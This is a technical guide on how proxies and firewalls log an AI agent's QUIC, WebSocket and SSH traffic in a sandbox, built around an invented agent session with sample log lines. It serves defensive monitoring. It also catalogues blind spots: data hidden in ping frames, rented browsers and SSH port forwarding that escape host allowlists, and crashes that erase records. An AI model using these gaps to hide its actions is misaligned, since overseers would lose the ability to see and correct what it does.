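Blocking UDP port 443 moves web traffic from QUIC to TCP only if the client retries over TCP. In *Applicability of the QUIC Transport Protocol*, a guide for application developers, Kühlewind and Trammell (2022) cite measurements in which between 3% and 5% of networks blocked all UDP. A program that uses QUIC will therefore fail on those networks unless it can fall back to another protocol, which for HTTP is TLS over TCP. A developer who writes a client with a QUIC library has to add this fallback, and a script that an agent writes for a single task may not have one.

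Even a major browser can fail to fall back to TCP. In 2026 a user called sam reported on Mozilla's bug tracker that Google Drive and YouTube often hung in Firefox on a company laptop behind a Zscaler proxy. The problem stopped when sam turned off a setting that enabled new code for racing connections. When a site offers HTTP/3, Firefox opens a connection in advance to test whether HTTP/3 works, so that connection must not use TCP. A Mozilla developer found that an ordinary page load could take over this test connection and then have no TCP attempt to fall back on. Firefox also did not open other connections to the site while the test was pending. Mozilla disabled the new code in Firefox 155 and 156 and fixed the bug in 157.

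If a browser in a sandbox had this fault, the firewall would log the blocked UDP packets and the proxy would log no later connection. The logs would look the same if the agent had given up on the page.

### Action B after the block

Suppose that the operator of the invented sandbox adds a rule that drops and logs outbound UDP packets to port 443. The browser finds the HTTPS record for `docs.example.org`, as before, and sends its first QUIC packet. The firewall might log it like this:

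```
09:02:05.320 DROP-UDP443 SRC=10.0.0.5 DST=203.0.113.20 LEN=1278 PROTO=UDP SPT=51544 DPT=443
```

There may be several such lines for one attempt, because the browser resends the packet when it gets no reply. After 300 milliseconds the browser starts a TCP connection, the redirect rule sends it to Squid, and the page loads over HTTP/2. Without TLS interception, Squid writes one line when the connection closes:

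```
1791363768.720  43100 10.0.0.5 TCP_TUNNEL/200 1561300 CONNECT 203.0.113.20:443 - ORIGINAL_DST/203.0.113.20 -
```

`ORIGINAL_DST` means that Squid connected to the address the browser chose. As with any redirected connection, the URL column contains only an address unless Squid peeks at the SNI and adds a second entry with the hostname.

All 30 requests fit into one tunnel because HTTP/2, like HTTP/3, can carry many requests at once over a single connection. If the server supported only HTTP/1.1, the browser would probably open several connections and Squid would log a tunnel for each.

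With interception, the log has 30 request lines after the CONNECT entry, of which these might be the first two:

```
1791363726.020    131 10.0.0.5 TCP_MISS/200 24310 GET https://docs.example.org/api/guide.html - ORIGINAL_DST/203.0.113.20 text/html
1791363726.214     58 10.0.0.5 TCP_MISS/200 9120 GET https://docs.example.org/css/site.css - ORIGINAL_DST/203.0.113.20 text/css
```

Blocking the port moves the page load from UDP, where Squid did not log it, to TCP, which Squid can log. The block does not decrypt the traffic, so the amount of detail in the log depends on interception, as it did for the ticket requests in action A.

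The firewall's entry and Squid's entries belong to the same page load, although the firewall blocked one connection and Squid allowed the other. An auditor can match them by client address, server address and time. A report that only counts blocked connections would list this page as a failure, even though the agent read it.

### Fortinet's log sample

A firewall's record of a blocked QUIC connection can be easy to misread. Fortinet's *Blocking QUIC manually* includes a real log entry from a test on a FortiGate firewall in November 2022. These are the fields that matter here:

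| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `srcip`, `srcport` | 10.1.100.141, 60268 | The client's address and port |
| `dstip`, `dstport` | 142.250.217.98, 443 | The server's address and port |
| `proto` | 17 | The number for UDP |
| `policyid`, `action` | 1, `accept` | Firewall policy 1 accepted the connection |
| `app`, `appid` | `QUIC`, 40169 | The firewall recognised the traffic as QUIC |
| `appact` | `drop-session` | Application control dropped the connection |
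| `utmaction` | `block` | The result of the security checks was a block |
| `sentpkt`, `sentbyte` | 5, 6390 | Packets and bytes from the client |
| `rcvdpkt`, `rcvdbyte` | 0, 0 | Packets and bytes from the server |
| `duration` | 183 | Seconds until the firewall closed its record |

The `accept` and the `block` come from two separate steps. FortiGate first compared the connection with its firewall policies, and policy 1 permitted it. It then applied the checks attached to that policy. One of these, application control, identifies the program or protocol behind the traffic, and the administrator had set it to block QUIC. FortiGate logs the first result in `action` and the second in `appact` and `utmaction`.

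A script that uses the `action` field to separate an agent's successful connections from denied ones would therefore count this `action="accept"` entry as a success, although the client received nothing. Zscaler's instructions for FortiGate avoid this problem with a policy that denies UDP ports 80 and 443 in the first step.

The byte counts fit a client that kept repeating its first message. Five packets and 6,390 bytes make 1,278 bytes per packet, which would be 1,250 bytes of QUIC data and 28 bytes of IP and UDP headers. QUIC clients pad their opening packets to at least 1,200 bytes, so 1,250 is just above the minimum. Kühlewind and Trammell want a client to fall back quickly when it has no sign that QUIC works on the network, and this client had none because no reply came back. For most of the 183 seconds, the client was probably inactive and the firewall was waiting for the connection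 to expire.

The entry contains no hostname. It also doesn't show whether the client then loaded the page over TCP, which would be a separate entry.

### What remains unrecorded

The firewall may keep no record of the block. Cisco's *How to Block QUIC Traffic* tells administrators to enable logging on the rule, because otherwise they get no information about blocked connections. Fortinet's *Blocking QUIC*, which covers its cloud service FortiSASE, describes a "Log Violation Traffic" option for the same purpose. The firewall in simedw's sandboxes drops UDP without logging it, so a QUIC attempt that never falls back to TCP would appear in neither the firewall log nor the proxy log.

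If the firewall logs the blocked attempt, the entry shows where the client tried to connect but not why. If the client then falls back to TCP, that connection reveals more. Otherwise, an auditor has only an address, a time and a few packets that could have been the start of a page load, an upload or a test of whether QUIC works. A packet capture might add the hostname from the SNI, but it won't contain a request because the client never got far enough to send one.

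Blocking UDP port 443 does not stop QUIC on other ports. A server's Alt-Svc header can name a different port for HTTP/3, so an ordinary browser may use one even when nobody is trying to avoid the rule. Broadcom says that blocking only port 443 on the appliance works best when a router or firewall blocks QUIC on the other ports. Its alternative is to reject all UDP except for the applications that need it. This is safer for a sandbox, where an operator can usually list the few services that an agent needs over UDP.

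A firewall can also block QUIC by recognising the protocol, as application control does in Fortinet's sample. Such a rule can work on any port and does not block other programs that use UDP port 443, but unlike a port rule, it depends on the firewall identifying the traffic correctly. Application control logs the name of a protocol, while a port rule logs a port.

Finally, the fallback connection may go into a tunnel that the proxy doesn't decrypt. In its guide, Cisco promises better visibility "with or without the SSL decryption enabled". Without decryption, the operator does gain a connection-level record but still cannot list the pages visited.

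### The case for blocking

Zscaler's main argument for blocking QUIC is that it cannot examine QUIC traffic, because its inspection of encrypted traffic needs information from a TCP session. If the network blocks QUIC, browsers fall back to TCP and inspection works. Zscaler says this fallback has no negative effect on users. Broadcom similarly says its appliance cannot fully intercept QUIC or HTTP/3 but can intercept the HTTP/2 and HTTP/1.1 connections that replace them.

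Cisco also calls blocking a best practice and says that the browser loses no functionality. Its guide describes QUIC as an experimental protocol with proprietary encryption, which is out of date. That description fit Google's early versions, but the IETF standard uses TLS 1.3. Blocking still helps a firewall that cannot decrypt QUIC, because the browser falls back to TCP.

Zscaler, Fortinet and Cloudflare also explain how to switch QUIC off in the browser, which avoids the failed attempt. The browser setting is a weak control for an agent that can start another browser or change its current browser's settings. Zscaler warns that Chrome's setting returns to its default whenever Chrome updates, and Cloudflare says that Safari has no such setting. An operator can use the browser setting to save time and keep the firewall rule to enforce the policy.

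### The case for inspecting HTTP/3

The alternative is to decrypt HTTP/3 and log its requests. Cloudflare's filtering proxy, Gateway, can do this, according to the company's *HTTP/3 inspection*. The operator has to install a certificate on each device, turn on TLS decryption, and turn on Gateway's UDP proxy, because the default proxy handles only TCP. Gateway then accepts the HTTP/3 connection from Firefox or Edge, decrypts and inspects the traffic, and connects to the destination server over HTTP/2.

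If both the UDP proxy and TLS decryption are on, Chrome instead cancels its HTTP/3 connections and retries over HTTP/2, which Gateway can inspect. It probably does this because it doesn't accept privately installed CAs for QUIC. If either setting is off, Chrome's HTTP/3 traffic bypasses inspection, although address and port rules still apply to the UDP packets. An operator who turned on TLS decryption but forgot the UDP proxy could have a detailed log of Chrome's HTTP/2 requests with no request lines for its HTTP/3 traffic and no sign that any were missing.

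Newer FortiGate firewalls can inspect HTTP/3 too, but only in flow mode, which examines traffic as it passes through. Fortinet says application control therefore no longer needs to block QUIC by default. In proxy mode, administrators can still block or monitor QUIC manually. For FortiSASE, Fortinet recommends blocking QUIC so that features that depend on decryption work. Whether to block QUIC therefore depends on the product and the mode, even for equipment from one company.

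If a client cannot fall back to TCP but trusts the proxy's CA, inspection can let its requests succeed and appear in the log, whereas a block would only stop them. But inspection takes more setup, including the certificate and the right settings, and the client has to accept it. If an agent's only browser is Chrome, its traffic ends up on HTTP/2 even with Cloudflare's inspection, so a block gives nearly the same log with less to configure. Blocking is the better default for most agent sandboxes, but inspection is worth the effort when a task needs HTTP/3.

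### The cost in speed

In *RACING between QUIC and TCP* (2022), a thread on a mailing list for QUIC developers, Yang points out that QUIC normally needs one round trip before the client can send a request, while TCP with TLS needs at least two. With the 70-millisecond round trip discussed there, QUIC would be ready after 70 milliseconds and TCP with TLS after 140. If a firewall drops the QUIC packets, Chrome's 300-millisecond head start for QUIC delays the first request to about 440 milliseconds. This extra delay occurs only when the browser tries HTTP/3, which is rare because it remembers the failure.

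QUIC can also be faster once the page is loading, because a lost packet delays only the streams whose data it carried. Chaudhary and colleagues report that, in Google's own measurements from 2017, QUIC cut the time for a Google search by 8% on desktop computers and 3.6% on phones. It also cut YouTube's rate of rebuffering (pausing to load) by 18% on desktop computers and 15% on phones.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the YouTube claim from outside Google and got more mixed results. They played 46 videos, each 40 to 100 minutes long, in Chrome on machines in Delhi, Bangalore, New York, Germany and Singapore. Every video ran in pairs of sessions, one with QUIC enabled and one with TCP only, while a traffic shaper held both to the same pattern of low and changing bandwidth. The patterns ranged from 64 to 2,048 kilobits per second. The dataset has 1,023 pairs and about 2,655 hours of streaming.

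At first, the sessions with QUIC enabled ran entirely over TCP, because the institute's firewall blocked QUIC and Chrome fell back. The researchers had to get a firewall exception before they could begin. The fallback showed that blocking QUIC works on Chrome and that a user may not notice the block.

They scored each session by picture quality, changes in quality and time spent stalled. TCP alone did better in 41% of pairs, the QUIC-enabled browser did better in 38.5%, and the remaining 20.5% showed no clear difference. The QUIC-enabled sessions stalled more in 51% of pairs.

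Their proposed explanation is that Chrome can fall back to TCP even without a firewall, because QUIC's handshake can fail on a slow connection and Chrome then treats QUIC as broken. In several extreme cases, Chrome sent no QUIC packets for 600 to 1,000 seconds. In half of the sessions with one of the slow patterns, TCP carried at least 40% of the data even though QUIC was enabled. Among the pairs in which TCP did better, the share of TCP traffic helped to predict later stalls or drops in quality in 70% of cases. That figure comes from a Granger causality test, which shows only that one series of measurements helps to predict another, so slow connections could have caused both the fallback and the stalls.

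The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested Google's QUIC before HTTP/3 became a standard, with one video service and at speeds far below those of a data centre. Its results weaken the claim that blocking QUIC always makes browsing worse, though they don't show that a block makes an agent's browser faster. The study also suggests turning QUIC off where QUIC connections are likely to fail. For an agent that spends seconds waiting for a model between page loads, a complete log is worth a few hundred milliseconds of extra delay.

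Chrome can fall back to TCP on a poor connection, so a page load over TCP doesn't prove that a firewall blocked QUIC. To confirm a block, an operator has to check the firewall rule and its log.

### The effect on new protocols

The other objection is that blocking makes the internet harder to improve. Many firewalls and similar devices expect TCP or UDP headers and interfere with anything else. APNIC's *a quic progress report* (2025) explains that QUIC's developers built it on UDP for this reason. Even so, when Google changed a single bit in QUIC's unencrypted header, some devices let a few packets through and then blocked the rest. Chaudhary and colleagues recount this episode and use Google's phrase for the wider problem, the "deployment impossibility cycle". If networks block whatever their equipment doesn't recognise, developers cannot deploy a new protocol widely, and equipment makers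 have little reason to support it.

Kühlewind and Trammell see a growing need for networks to allow UDP on the ports that QUIC uses. They also warn that falling back to TCP reduces protection because it exposes control information that other devices can read and alter. Using an old TLS version would also weaken the encryption.

These are good reasons for an internet provider not to block QUIC for its customers, who never asked for their traffic to be inspected. They matter much less in a sandbox, where the operator owns the client and wants a record of what it does. The control information that TCP exposes helps the operator see when a connection ends and which data was retransmitted. Clients already need a fallback for networks that block all UDP, so blocking QUIC in a sandbox requires no new work from developers. The operator should still keep TLS 1.3 on the fallback connection, and can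 make an exception for a host if a task needs HTTP/3, but traffic to that host will then bypass the proxy's log unless the proxy can inspect HTTP/3.

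## WebSocket connections: one log line for a long exchange

Action C, the 40-minute WebSocket, runs over TCP, so it can reach the proxy even without a rule blocking UDP. A WebSocket connection starts as an HTTP request, then becomes a two-way stream of non-HTTP messages. A proxy that writes one line per request can log the opening request, but the messages that follow get no lines of their own because they are not requests.

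Before WebSockets, a web page that needed live updates had to request them from the server repeatedly, and it sent its own messages as separate requests. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011), also known as RFC 6455, replaced this polling with a single TCP connection on which either side can send at any time. Polling was wasteful because every message needed its own HTTP headers, but it let a proxy log each message as a request.

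### The opening handshake

A WebSocket address begins with `ws://`, or with `wss://` if the connection uses TLS. The client connects and sends a GET request that asks the server to change protocols:

```
GET /session/8f2c HTTP/1.1
Host: browser.example.net
Upgrade: websocket
Connection: Upgrade
Sec-WebSocket-Key: dGhlIHNhbXBsZSBub25jZQ==
Sec-WebSocket-Version: 13
```

If the server agrees, it responds with status 101, "Switching Protocols", and a `Sec-WebSocket-Accept` header. To compute the header's value, it appends a fixed string from the standard to the client's key, takes the SHA-1 hash and encodes the result as text. For the key above, the value is `s3pPLMBiTxaQ9kYGzzhZRbK+xOo=`. A correct value shows the client that the server understood the request as a WebSocket handshake, but it doesn't prove the identity of either side. If the server responds with any other status, the connection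 remains HTTP.

Two optional headers can help an auditor whose proxy logs them. `Sec-WebSocket-Protocol` names the application protocol the messages will follow. `Origin` names the site whose script opened the connection. Browsers send it, but other programs can omit or fake it.

A client configured to use a proxy first sends a CONNECT request, then performs the WebSocket handshake inside the tunnel. It does this even for unencrypted `ws://` addresses, as in Fette and Melnikov's example, `CONNECT example.com:80`. The proxy may therefore log only a tunnel, even though it could have read all the traffic inside. A proxy that permits CONNECT only to port 443, like the one in INNOQ's post, would refuse that request.

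### Frames and messages

After the 101, both sides send their messages in frames. Each frame has a short header followed by the data, or payload.

| Field | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| FIN | 1 bit | Whether this is the last frame of the message |
| RSV1 to RSV3 | 3 bits | Reserved for extensions such as compression |
| Opcode | 4 bits | 1 for text, 2 for binary data, 0 for a continuation, 8 for close, 9 for ping, 10 for pong |
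| Mask | 1 bit | Whether the sender masked the payload |
| Length | 7 bits, plus 2 or 8 bytes for longer payloads | The size of the payload |
| Masking key | 4 bytes, if the mask bit is 1 | The value needed to unmask the payload |

If a server sends the text "Hello", the frame is `81 05 48 65 6c 6c 6f` in hexadecimal. The first byte marks a complete text message, the second gives a length of five, and the rest are the letters. If a client sends the same text, the frame might be `81 85 37 fa 21 3d 7f 9f 4d 51 58`. Its second byte gives the same length but has the mask bit set, and the next four bytes are the key. The client XORs each letter with one byte of the key, so H (`48`) becomes `7f` with the key byte `37`.

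Clients have to mask every frame with a new random key. Masking stops a malicious web page from choosing the exact bytes its browser sends, which the page might otherwise use to confuse a proxy. It doesn't keep the data secret, because the key is in the frame. But when an auditor searches the raw decrypted bytes for a keyword, the search can find the server's words but not the agent's, unless the tool unmasks the frames first.

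A sender can also split a long message into several frames, and a proxy in between may merge or split frames if the two sides have not agreed to use any extensions. The number of frames may therefore differ from the number of messages.

Pings keep a connection alive or test whether the other side still responds. The receiver must return a pong with the same data. A connection can therefore stay open for hours without carrying any messages while its byte count slowly grows.

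To end the connection, one side sends a close frame, usually with a status code, and the other replies with its own. Code 1000 means that the connection has served its purpose, and 1008 means that the side sending the code received a message that violated its policy. Software reports code 1006 locally when the connection ended without a close frame, for instance because the network failed, and never sends it in a frame. The two sides can report different codes for one connection if both started to close it at about the same time.

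### Compression

Many clients and servers compress their messages. *Compression Extensions for WebSocket* (Yoshino, 2015) defines the usual method, `permessage-deflate`, which the two sides agree on in the handshake. The sender sets the RSV1 bit on the first frame of each compressed message.

The sender can normally refer back to as much as 32,768 bytes of text from its earlier messages. In Yoshino's example, a client sends "Hello" twice. The first compressed payload takes seven bytes and the second takes five, because the second points to the first. A recorder that starts in the middle of a connection may be unable to decompress later messages, even with the TLS keys, because it lacks the earlier text they refer to. The two sides can agree to compress each message independently, which avoids this problem but saves less space.

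Compression also makes byte counts a poor measure of content, because repetitive text takes far fewer bytes to send than its length suggests.

### WebSockets over HTTP/2 and HTTP/3

HTTP/2 carries many requests over one connection, so a client cannot switch the whole connection to another protocol. McManus (2018), in *Bootstrapping WebSockets with HTTP/2*, RFC 8441, gives the WebSocket a single stream of the connection and leaves the other streams free for ordinary requests. The client opens that stream with an extended form of CONNECT:

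```
:method = CONNECT
:protocol = websocket
:scheme = https
:authority = browser.example.net
:path = /session/8f2c
```

The server accepts with status 200 instead of 101, and this version of the handshake has no `Upgrade` header or key. The frames that follow are the same. *Bootstrapping WebSockets with HTTP/3* (Hamilton, 2022, RFC 9220) applies the same method to HTTP/3, which an ordinary forward proxy does not relay.

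A proxy that identifies WebSockets by a GET request and a 101 response will not recognise the newer handshakes. It might log one as an ordinary successful request because the status is 200, or treat it as a tunnel to the named host because the method is CONNECT. McManus expressly forbids treating the extended form of CONNECT as a tunnel to that host.

A client may use extended CONNECT only after the other end of its HTTP/2 connection, which under interception is the proxy, has announced support for it. A proxy that doesn't support extended CONNECT shouldn't announce it, and the client will then normally open an HTTP/1.1 connection and use the older handshake. The risk is greater when the proxy forwards these WebSockets correctly but the scripts that analyse its log still search for status 101. A proxy hosted on foss.global (2026) gained support in March and translates the HTTP/2 handshake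 into the HTTP/1.1 form for the server behind it, so the same WebSocket can be a CONNECT with status 200 on the client side and a GET with status 101 on the server side.

Without interception, the client sends the proxy an ordinary CONNECT request. If the client and server use HTTP/2 inside the resulting tunnel, a WebSocket and dozens of page requests can share it, and the proxy's log line gives one byte count and one duration for all of them.

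### Where agents use WebSockets

Some model services use WebSockets because conversation requires data to flow in both directions at once. OpenAI's Realtime API and Google's Gemini Live API accept them for spoken conversation, with the audio split into many small messages. The Realtime API also offers WebRTC, which normally sends audio over UDP, bypassing an HTTP proxy. OpenAI's Responses API, which agents use for text and tool calls, also has a WebSocket mode. It lets an agent make 50 model calls over one connection instead of sending 50 HTTP requests.

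Agents also use WebSockets to control browsers. The Chrome DevTools Protocol lets another program operate Chrome by exchanging JSON messages with it, normally over a WebSocket. The program sends commands such as `Page.navigate` to load an address and `Input.dispatchMouseEvent` to press a mouse button. The browser replies to each command and also reports events, such as a page loading. Several companies rent out browsers that agents control this way.

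Where the browser runs determines which traffic the proxy can record. If it runs in the sandbox, the DevTools connection normally stays inside the sandbox and never reaches the proxy, but the browser's page requests do. If it runs at a rental company, the proxy relays only the DevTools connection. The browser loads pages from the company's network, so the sites it visits don't appear in the operator's log. A list of permitted hosts then no longer limits which sites the agent can visit, because the only host it needs is the rental company's.

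### Action C in three configurations

Suppose the agent in the invented session rents a browser to reproduce the bug in an online shop. Its client is configured with the proxy's address and opens `wss://browser.example.net/session/8f2c` at 09:05. By 09:45 the two sides have exchanged 1,200 messages: 300 commands, 300 replies and 600 events. Sixty of the replies are screenshots.

If the proxy only relays the tunnel, Squid writes one line at the end:

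```
1791366300.640 2400640 10.0.0.5 TCP_TUNNEL/200 16518400 CONNECT browser.example.net:443 - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.40 -
```

This line differs from the one for the ticket requests in action A only in the host and the numbers. It doesn't show that the tunnel contained a WebSocket. A 16 MB download over a slow connection could have produced it.

If the proxy intercepts TLS but does not parse frames, the log has two lines:

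```
1791363900.110      48 10.0.0.5 NONE_NONE/200 0 CONNECT browser.example.net:443 - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.40 -
1791366300.640 2400410 10.0.0.5 TCP_TUNNEL/101 16512900 GET https://browser.example.net/session/8f2c - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.40 -
```

The path in the second line may identify the browser session, which the operator could look up with the rental company. The status 101 shows that the connection changed protocols, but not which protocol it changed to. The line gives request-level detail for only one request, and for the other 40 minutes it contains no more than a connection-level record would.

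mitmproxy can record the messages themselves. Two of the 1,200 might look like this, in simplified form:

```
09:24:51.207  from client  {"id":161,"method":"Page.navigate","params":{"url":"https://shop.example.com/orders/77"}}
09:24:58.640  from client  {"id":164,"method":"Input.dispatchMouseEvent","params":{"type":"mousePressed","x":412,"y":630,"button":"left"}}
```

The first message loads an order. The second presses the mouse button 412 pixels from the left and 630 from the top, which could be on a "View invoice" link or a "Refund" button. Even with the message contents recorded, an investigator would have to find the last screenshot before 09:24:58 to see what was there.

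| Question about action C | Tunnel | Interception only | Frames recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which host did the agent contact? | `browser.example.net` | `browser.example.net` | `browser.example.net` |
| Was it a WebSocket? | Unknown | Probably, from the 101 | Yes |
| How many messages were there? | Unknown | Unknown | 1,200 |
| Which sites did the browser visit? | Unknown | Unknown | The addresses in the commands and events |
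| What did the agent click? | Unknown | Unknown | The coordinates, and often a screenshot |

### Halfway through the connection

Suppose that the shop reports an unexpected refund at 09:25, and an investigator opens the proxy's log while the agent is still working.

In the tunnel configuration, the access log will have no entry for the WebSocket until the connection closes in another 20 minutes. With interception, the log already has the CONNECT line from 09:05, so the investigator knows the host and the starting time, but the line with the path is still missing.

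An investigator can check the proxy itself for connections that are still open. Squid's management interface has a report of active requests. Broadcom's Edge SWG appliance has an "Active Sessions" page, and Broadcom's *Edge SWG (ProxySG) handling Websocket traffic* explains how to filter it for WebSockets, although the WebSocket label may appear only if the appliance intercepts TLS. These lists show only current activity, so somebody has to check them while the connection is open, or a script has to save a copy at regular intervals.

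mitmproxy holds about 600 messages in memory by then, each with the time at which it arrived, and an investigator with access to its interface can read them. But its built-in option for saving traffic to a file writes a WebSocket connection only after it ends. To get messages onto disk as they arrive, the operator has to write a small program, which mitmproxy then runs for every message. For an agent that holds connections open for hours, this program is worth writing, because a complete record that arrives after the damage is of no use for stopping the agent.

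### If the proxy restarts

A proxy can write out the data it holds before it exits if it shuts down in an orderly way, but not if it crashes. For instance, mitmproxy saves its unfinished connections during an orderly shutdown if it is writing to a file.

Suppose the proxy crashes at 09:25 and restarts immediately. The agent's client gets no close frame and reports code 1006. Fette and Melnikov recommend that a client wait a short random time, for example up to five seconds, before reconnecting, so that a failure doesn't bring every client back at once. The client opens a new WebSocket, and at 09:45 Squid logs a connection that lasted just under 20 minutes. The exchange before the crash, including the order page and the mouse click, has no log line. Nothing in the log suggests an earlier connection existed, unless the proxy had intercepted TLS and already written its CONNECT line.

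mitmproxy's messages from the first half are gone too, unless a program had been saving them one by one. An operator can narrow the gap by having the proxy record the start of each connection as well as its end, and by keeping a log of the proxy's own restarts. Any connection that started before a restart and has no closing line is then easy to find.

Timeouts can also split one session into several lines. The proxy on foss.global had an idle-connection timer that could fire while data was still flowing, until its developers fixed it. If a timeout like this breaks an agent's connection every few minutes, the log will contain many short entries, which an auditor could mistake for separate sessions.

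### Long responses that remain HTTP

Server-sent events are a simpler way for a server to send a series of messages. The client makes an ordinary request, and the server keeps its response open and adds lines of text to it. Messages travel only from server to client, but that is enough to send a language model's answer a few words at a time, so many model APIs use server-sent events.

An intercepting proxy can log these responses better than WebSockets because each model call is a separate request with its own URL, so 50 calls produce 50 lines. The timing problem remains for long responses. The status can also be misleading because the server sends 200 at the start. If the model fails halfway through its answer, the log line still shows 200, and the error message is somewhere in the response body.

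The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, has a transport called Streamable HTTP. In the 2025 versions of the standard, the client sends every message to the server as a POST request to one address. The server replies with either a single JSON document or a stream of events. The client can also keep a GET request open to receive messages that the server initiates.

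Tool calls over this transport therefore count as requests, and a log with interception will have a line for each. But they all go to the same URL, and the tool's name is in the body, so a call that reads a calendar and a call that deletes a customer's records can produce lines that differ only in time and size. Identifying the agent's actions, rather than just counting them, requires a copy of the bodies.

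A proxy that copies bodies may receive a response that doesn't end for an hour. If it waits for the whole body before forwarding it, the client gets nothing until the response ends. If the proxy forwards each piece as it arrives, it might not keep a copy. Version 12 of mitmproxy added a feature that stores streamed bodies.

### Recording, tunnelling or refusing

Of the products here, mitmproxy keeps the fullest record of a WebSocket. It stores each message's direction, type, content and time, and joins fragments so that one entry is one message. A smaller intercepting proxy by usk6666 stores each data frame as its own entry, so counts from the two tools may differ. mitmproxy also marks messages that it blocked or that an operator inserted. An auditor needs these marks to tell which messages never reached the server and which did not come from the agent. When the connection ends, mitmproxy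 adds the close code, the reason and which side closed first.

The record still has gaps. According to mitmproxy's *Protocols*, the proxy forwards pings and pongs but writes their data only to its event log, not with the stored messages. A ping can carry up to 125 bytes of any data, which is enough for most passwords and API keys. An agent's program could send a secret that way, and an auditor who read only the stored messages would miss it. mitmproxy can decompress messages, but if the two sides agree on an extension it doesn't know, it logs a warning and passes the data through unchanged.

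Broadcom's appliance allows WebSockets and labels them in its log. When it intercepts TLS, the log entry has the status 101, the action `TCP_WEBSOCKET`, the method GET, and the scheme, host, port and path. The action is clearer than the status alone, because other protocols also use 101. Without interception, the appliance treats the WebSocket like any other tunnel. The sample entry applies to WebSockets over HTTP/1.1, so a script that relies on it should also be tested on the HTTP/2 form.

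Other proxies refuse the upgrade. Diladele's *HTTP Upgrade and Web Sockets* explains that the company's Web Filtering Proxy stops browsers from changing protocols when it inspects HTTPS, because the binary formats that follow are hard to inspect. Squid also removes the `Upgrade` header from requests unless the administrator permits the protocol in the `http_upgrade_request_protocols` setting, so the second configuration of action C depends on that setting.

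Refusing a WebSocket upgrade keeps unreadable messages out of the network. It can also improve the log, because some web applications fall back to polling when a WebSocket fails, and an intercepting proxy can record each poll as a request. A program that needs the DevTools Protocol has no such fallback and will fail. Diladele's remedy is to exclude a site that needs WebSockets from filtering. The proxy then relays everything to that site as an opaque tunnel, including SFTP and any other protocol over TCP, and the operator loses the request lines for the rest of the site too. For an agent, it is safer to allow the upgrade at a few named hosts and keep interception on.

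### The cost of keeping every message

In the invented session, the 60 screenshots average 240 KB each and make up 14.4 MB of the 16.5 MB the client received. At that rate, an hour of browsing produces about 25 MB, and 100 agents browsing eight hours a day produce about 20 GB daily. Most companies can store that much cheaply. Connections that carry audio or video could need much more storage.

The contents are a bigger worry than the size. If the agent logs in to the shop, the recorded commands include the password it types. The screenshots show customers' names and addresses, and a voice service's messages contain recordings of people who may not know that a proxy keeps a copy. This archive is an attractive target for thieves, and the operator may have legal duties to protect it, delete it on time or tell people it exists.

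An operator can keep different parts of the messages for different lengths of time. A program in the proxy could store the time, direction, type and length of each message for as long as the ordinary log is kept, and the agent's commands, with typed text removed, for a few weeks. It could delete the screenshots after a day or two, since they take up most of the space and hold much of the private data. But the investigator of the refund would want that screenshot, and it would be gone if a complaint arrived after a week.

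## SSH sessions and Git over SSH

In action D, the agent pushes 8 MB of code to a Git server over SSH. Most developers use Git to keep successive versions of their code. A commit is a saved set of changes, a branch is a named line of commits, and a push uploads new commits to a project's repository on a server. SSH (Secure Shell) is an encrypted protocol for logging in to another machine and running commands there. Git can also use SSH to send its data.

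Unlike a WebSocket connection, which starts as an HTTP request, SSH contains no HTTP, so an HTTP proxy can only relay it through a CONNECT tunnel or refuse it.

### How an SSH connection opens

*The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (RFC 4251; Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) divides SSH into three layers. The transport layer encrypts the connection and checks the server's identity, the user authentication layer logs the client in, and the connection layer carries commands and files.

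The client opens a TCP connection, normally to port 22. Each side then sends a line of plain text, often called the banner, such as `SSH-2.0-OpenSSH_10.0`. According to *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006), the banner gives the protocol version and the software name, and can be up to 255 characters long.

In the key exchange that follows, each side lists the encryption methods it supports, and the two calculate a shared secret from numbers they exchange unencrypted. The server also sends its public host key, which identifies it, and signs a hash of the exchange with the matching private key. The client checks the signature and compares the host key with the one it expects. From then on, both sides encrypt their packets.

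Next the client logs in, usually with a password or its own key pair. An observer cannot read the username. On GitHub, the username would reveal little anyway, because every SSH user logs in as `git` and GitHub identifies the account by the key.

### Many channels in one connection

After the login, the client opens one or more channels, which are separate streams of data inside the encrypted connection. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Connection Protocol*, define the messages that start each kind of work:

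| What the agent does | What its client sends, encrypted |
|---|---|
| Opens a terminal on the server | A `shell` request |
| Runs one command | An `exec` request with the command |
| Transfers files with SFTP | A `subsystem` request with the name `sftp` |
| Connects to a third machine through the server | A `direct-tcpip` message with that machine's host and port |

To push, a Git client uses `exec` to ask the server to run a command such as `git-receive-pack 'shop/checkout.git'`, where the quoted part is the repository. The server lists its branches, the client names the branches to change and sends the commits, and the server reports a result for each branch. A clone or fetch, which downloads code, runs `git-upload-pack` instead. The commands are named for what the server does, so "receive" means a push.

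OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, can keep a connection open and reuse it for later commands. With this option on, an agent could push to four repositories, copy a directory and run 50 commands while the proxy logs only one tunnel.

The `direct-tcpip` message creates a bigger gap in the proxy's log because it also hides destinations. If the proxy permits SSH to a build server, the agent's client can have that server connect to a database or an outside website and relay the data, which is called port forwarding. The log records only the build server, and the proxy's list of permitted hosts doesn't restrict the second connection.

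The client can also set up forwarding in reverse, by sending a `tcpip-forward` request for the server to accept connections on a port and pass them back. Someone outside could then reach a program in the sandbox through a connection that the log shows as outgoing. Forwarded connections can continue after the agent has closed its shell.

GitHub does not offer a shell or port forwarding over SSH, so allowing SSH to GitHub exposes far less than allowing it to a general-purpose server.

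### Why TLS interception does not work

SSH has its own handshake and does not use TLS, so installing the proxy's CA in the sandbox makes no difference.

An SSH client normally keeps a file that pairs each hostname with a host key. If a device in the middle presents its own key, it won't match the one on file, and OpenSSH by default refuses to connect. The device could present the server's real public key instead, but without the server's private key it couldn't produce the signature that the client checks. A CA can also certify SSH host keys, but the client has to trust that CA specifically for SSH.

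An SSH client's first connection to a server is open to interception because the client may have no key to compare. Ylonen and Lonvick's SSH specification allows the client to accept an unknown key, save it and check it on later connections, which makes SSH easier to use but doesn't protect the first connection. If a sandbox starts empty for every run, this risk returns each time. OpenSSH would normally ask a person whether to accept the key, but an operator may have turned off this prompt so that the agent can work unattended. A device between the client and the server, whether the operator's or an attacker's, could then read the session. Installing the expected host keys in the sandbox in advance is safer.

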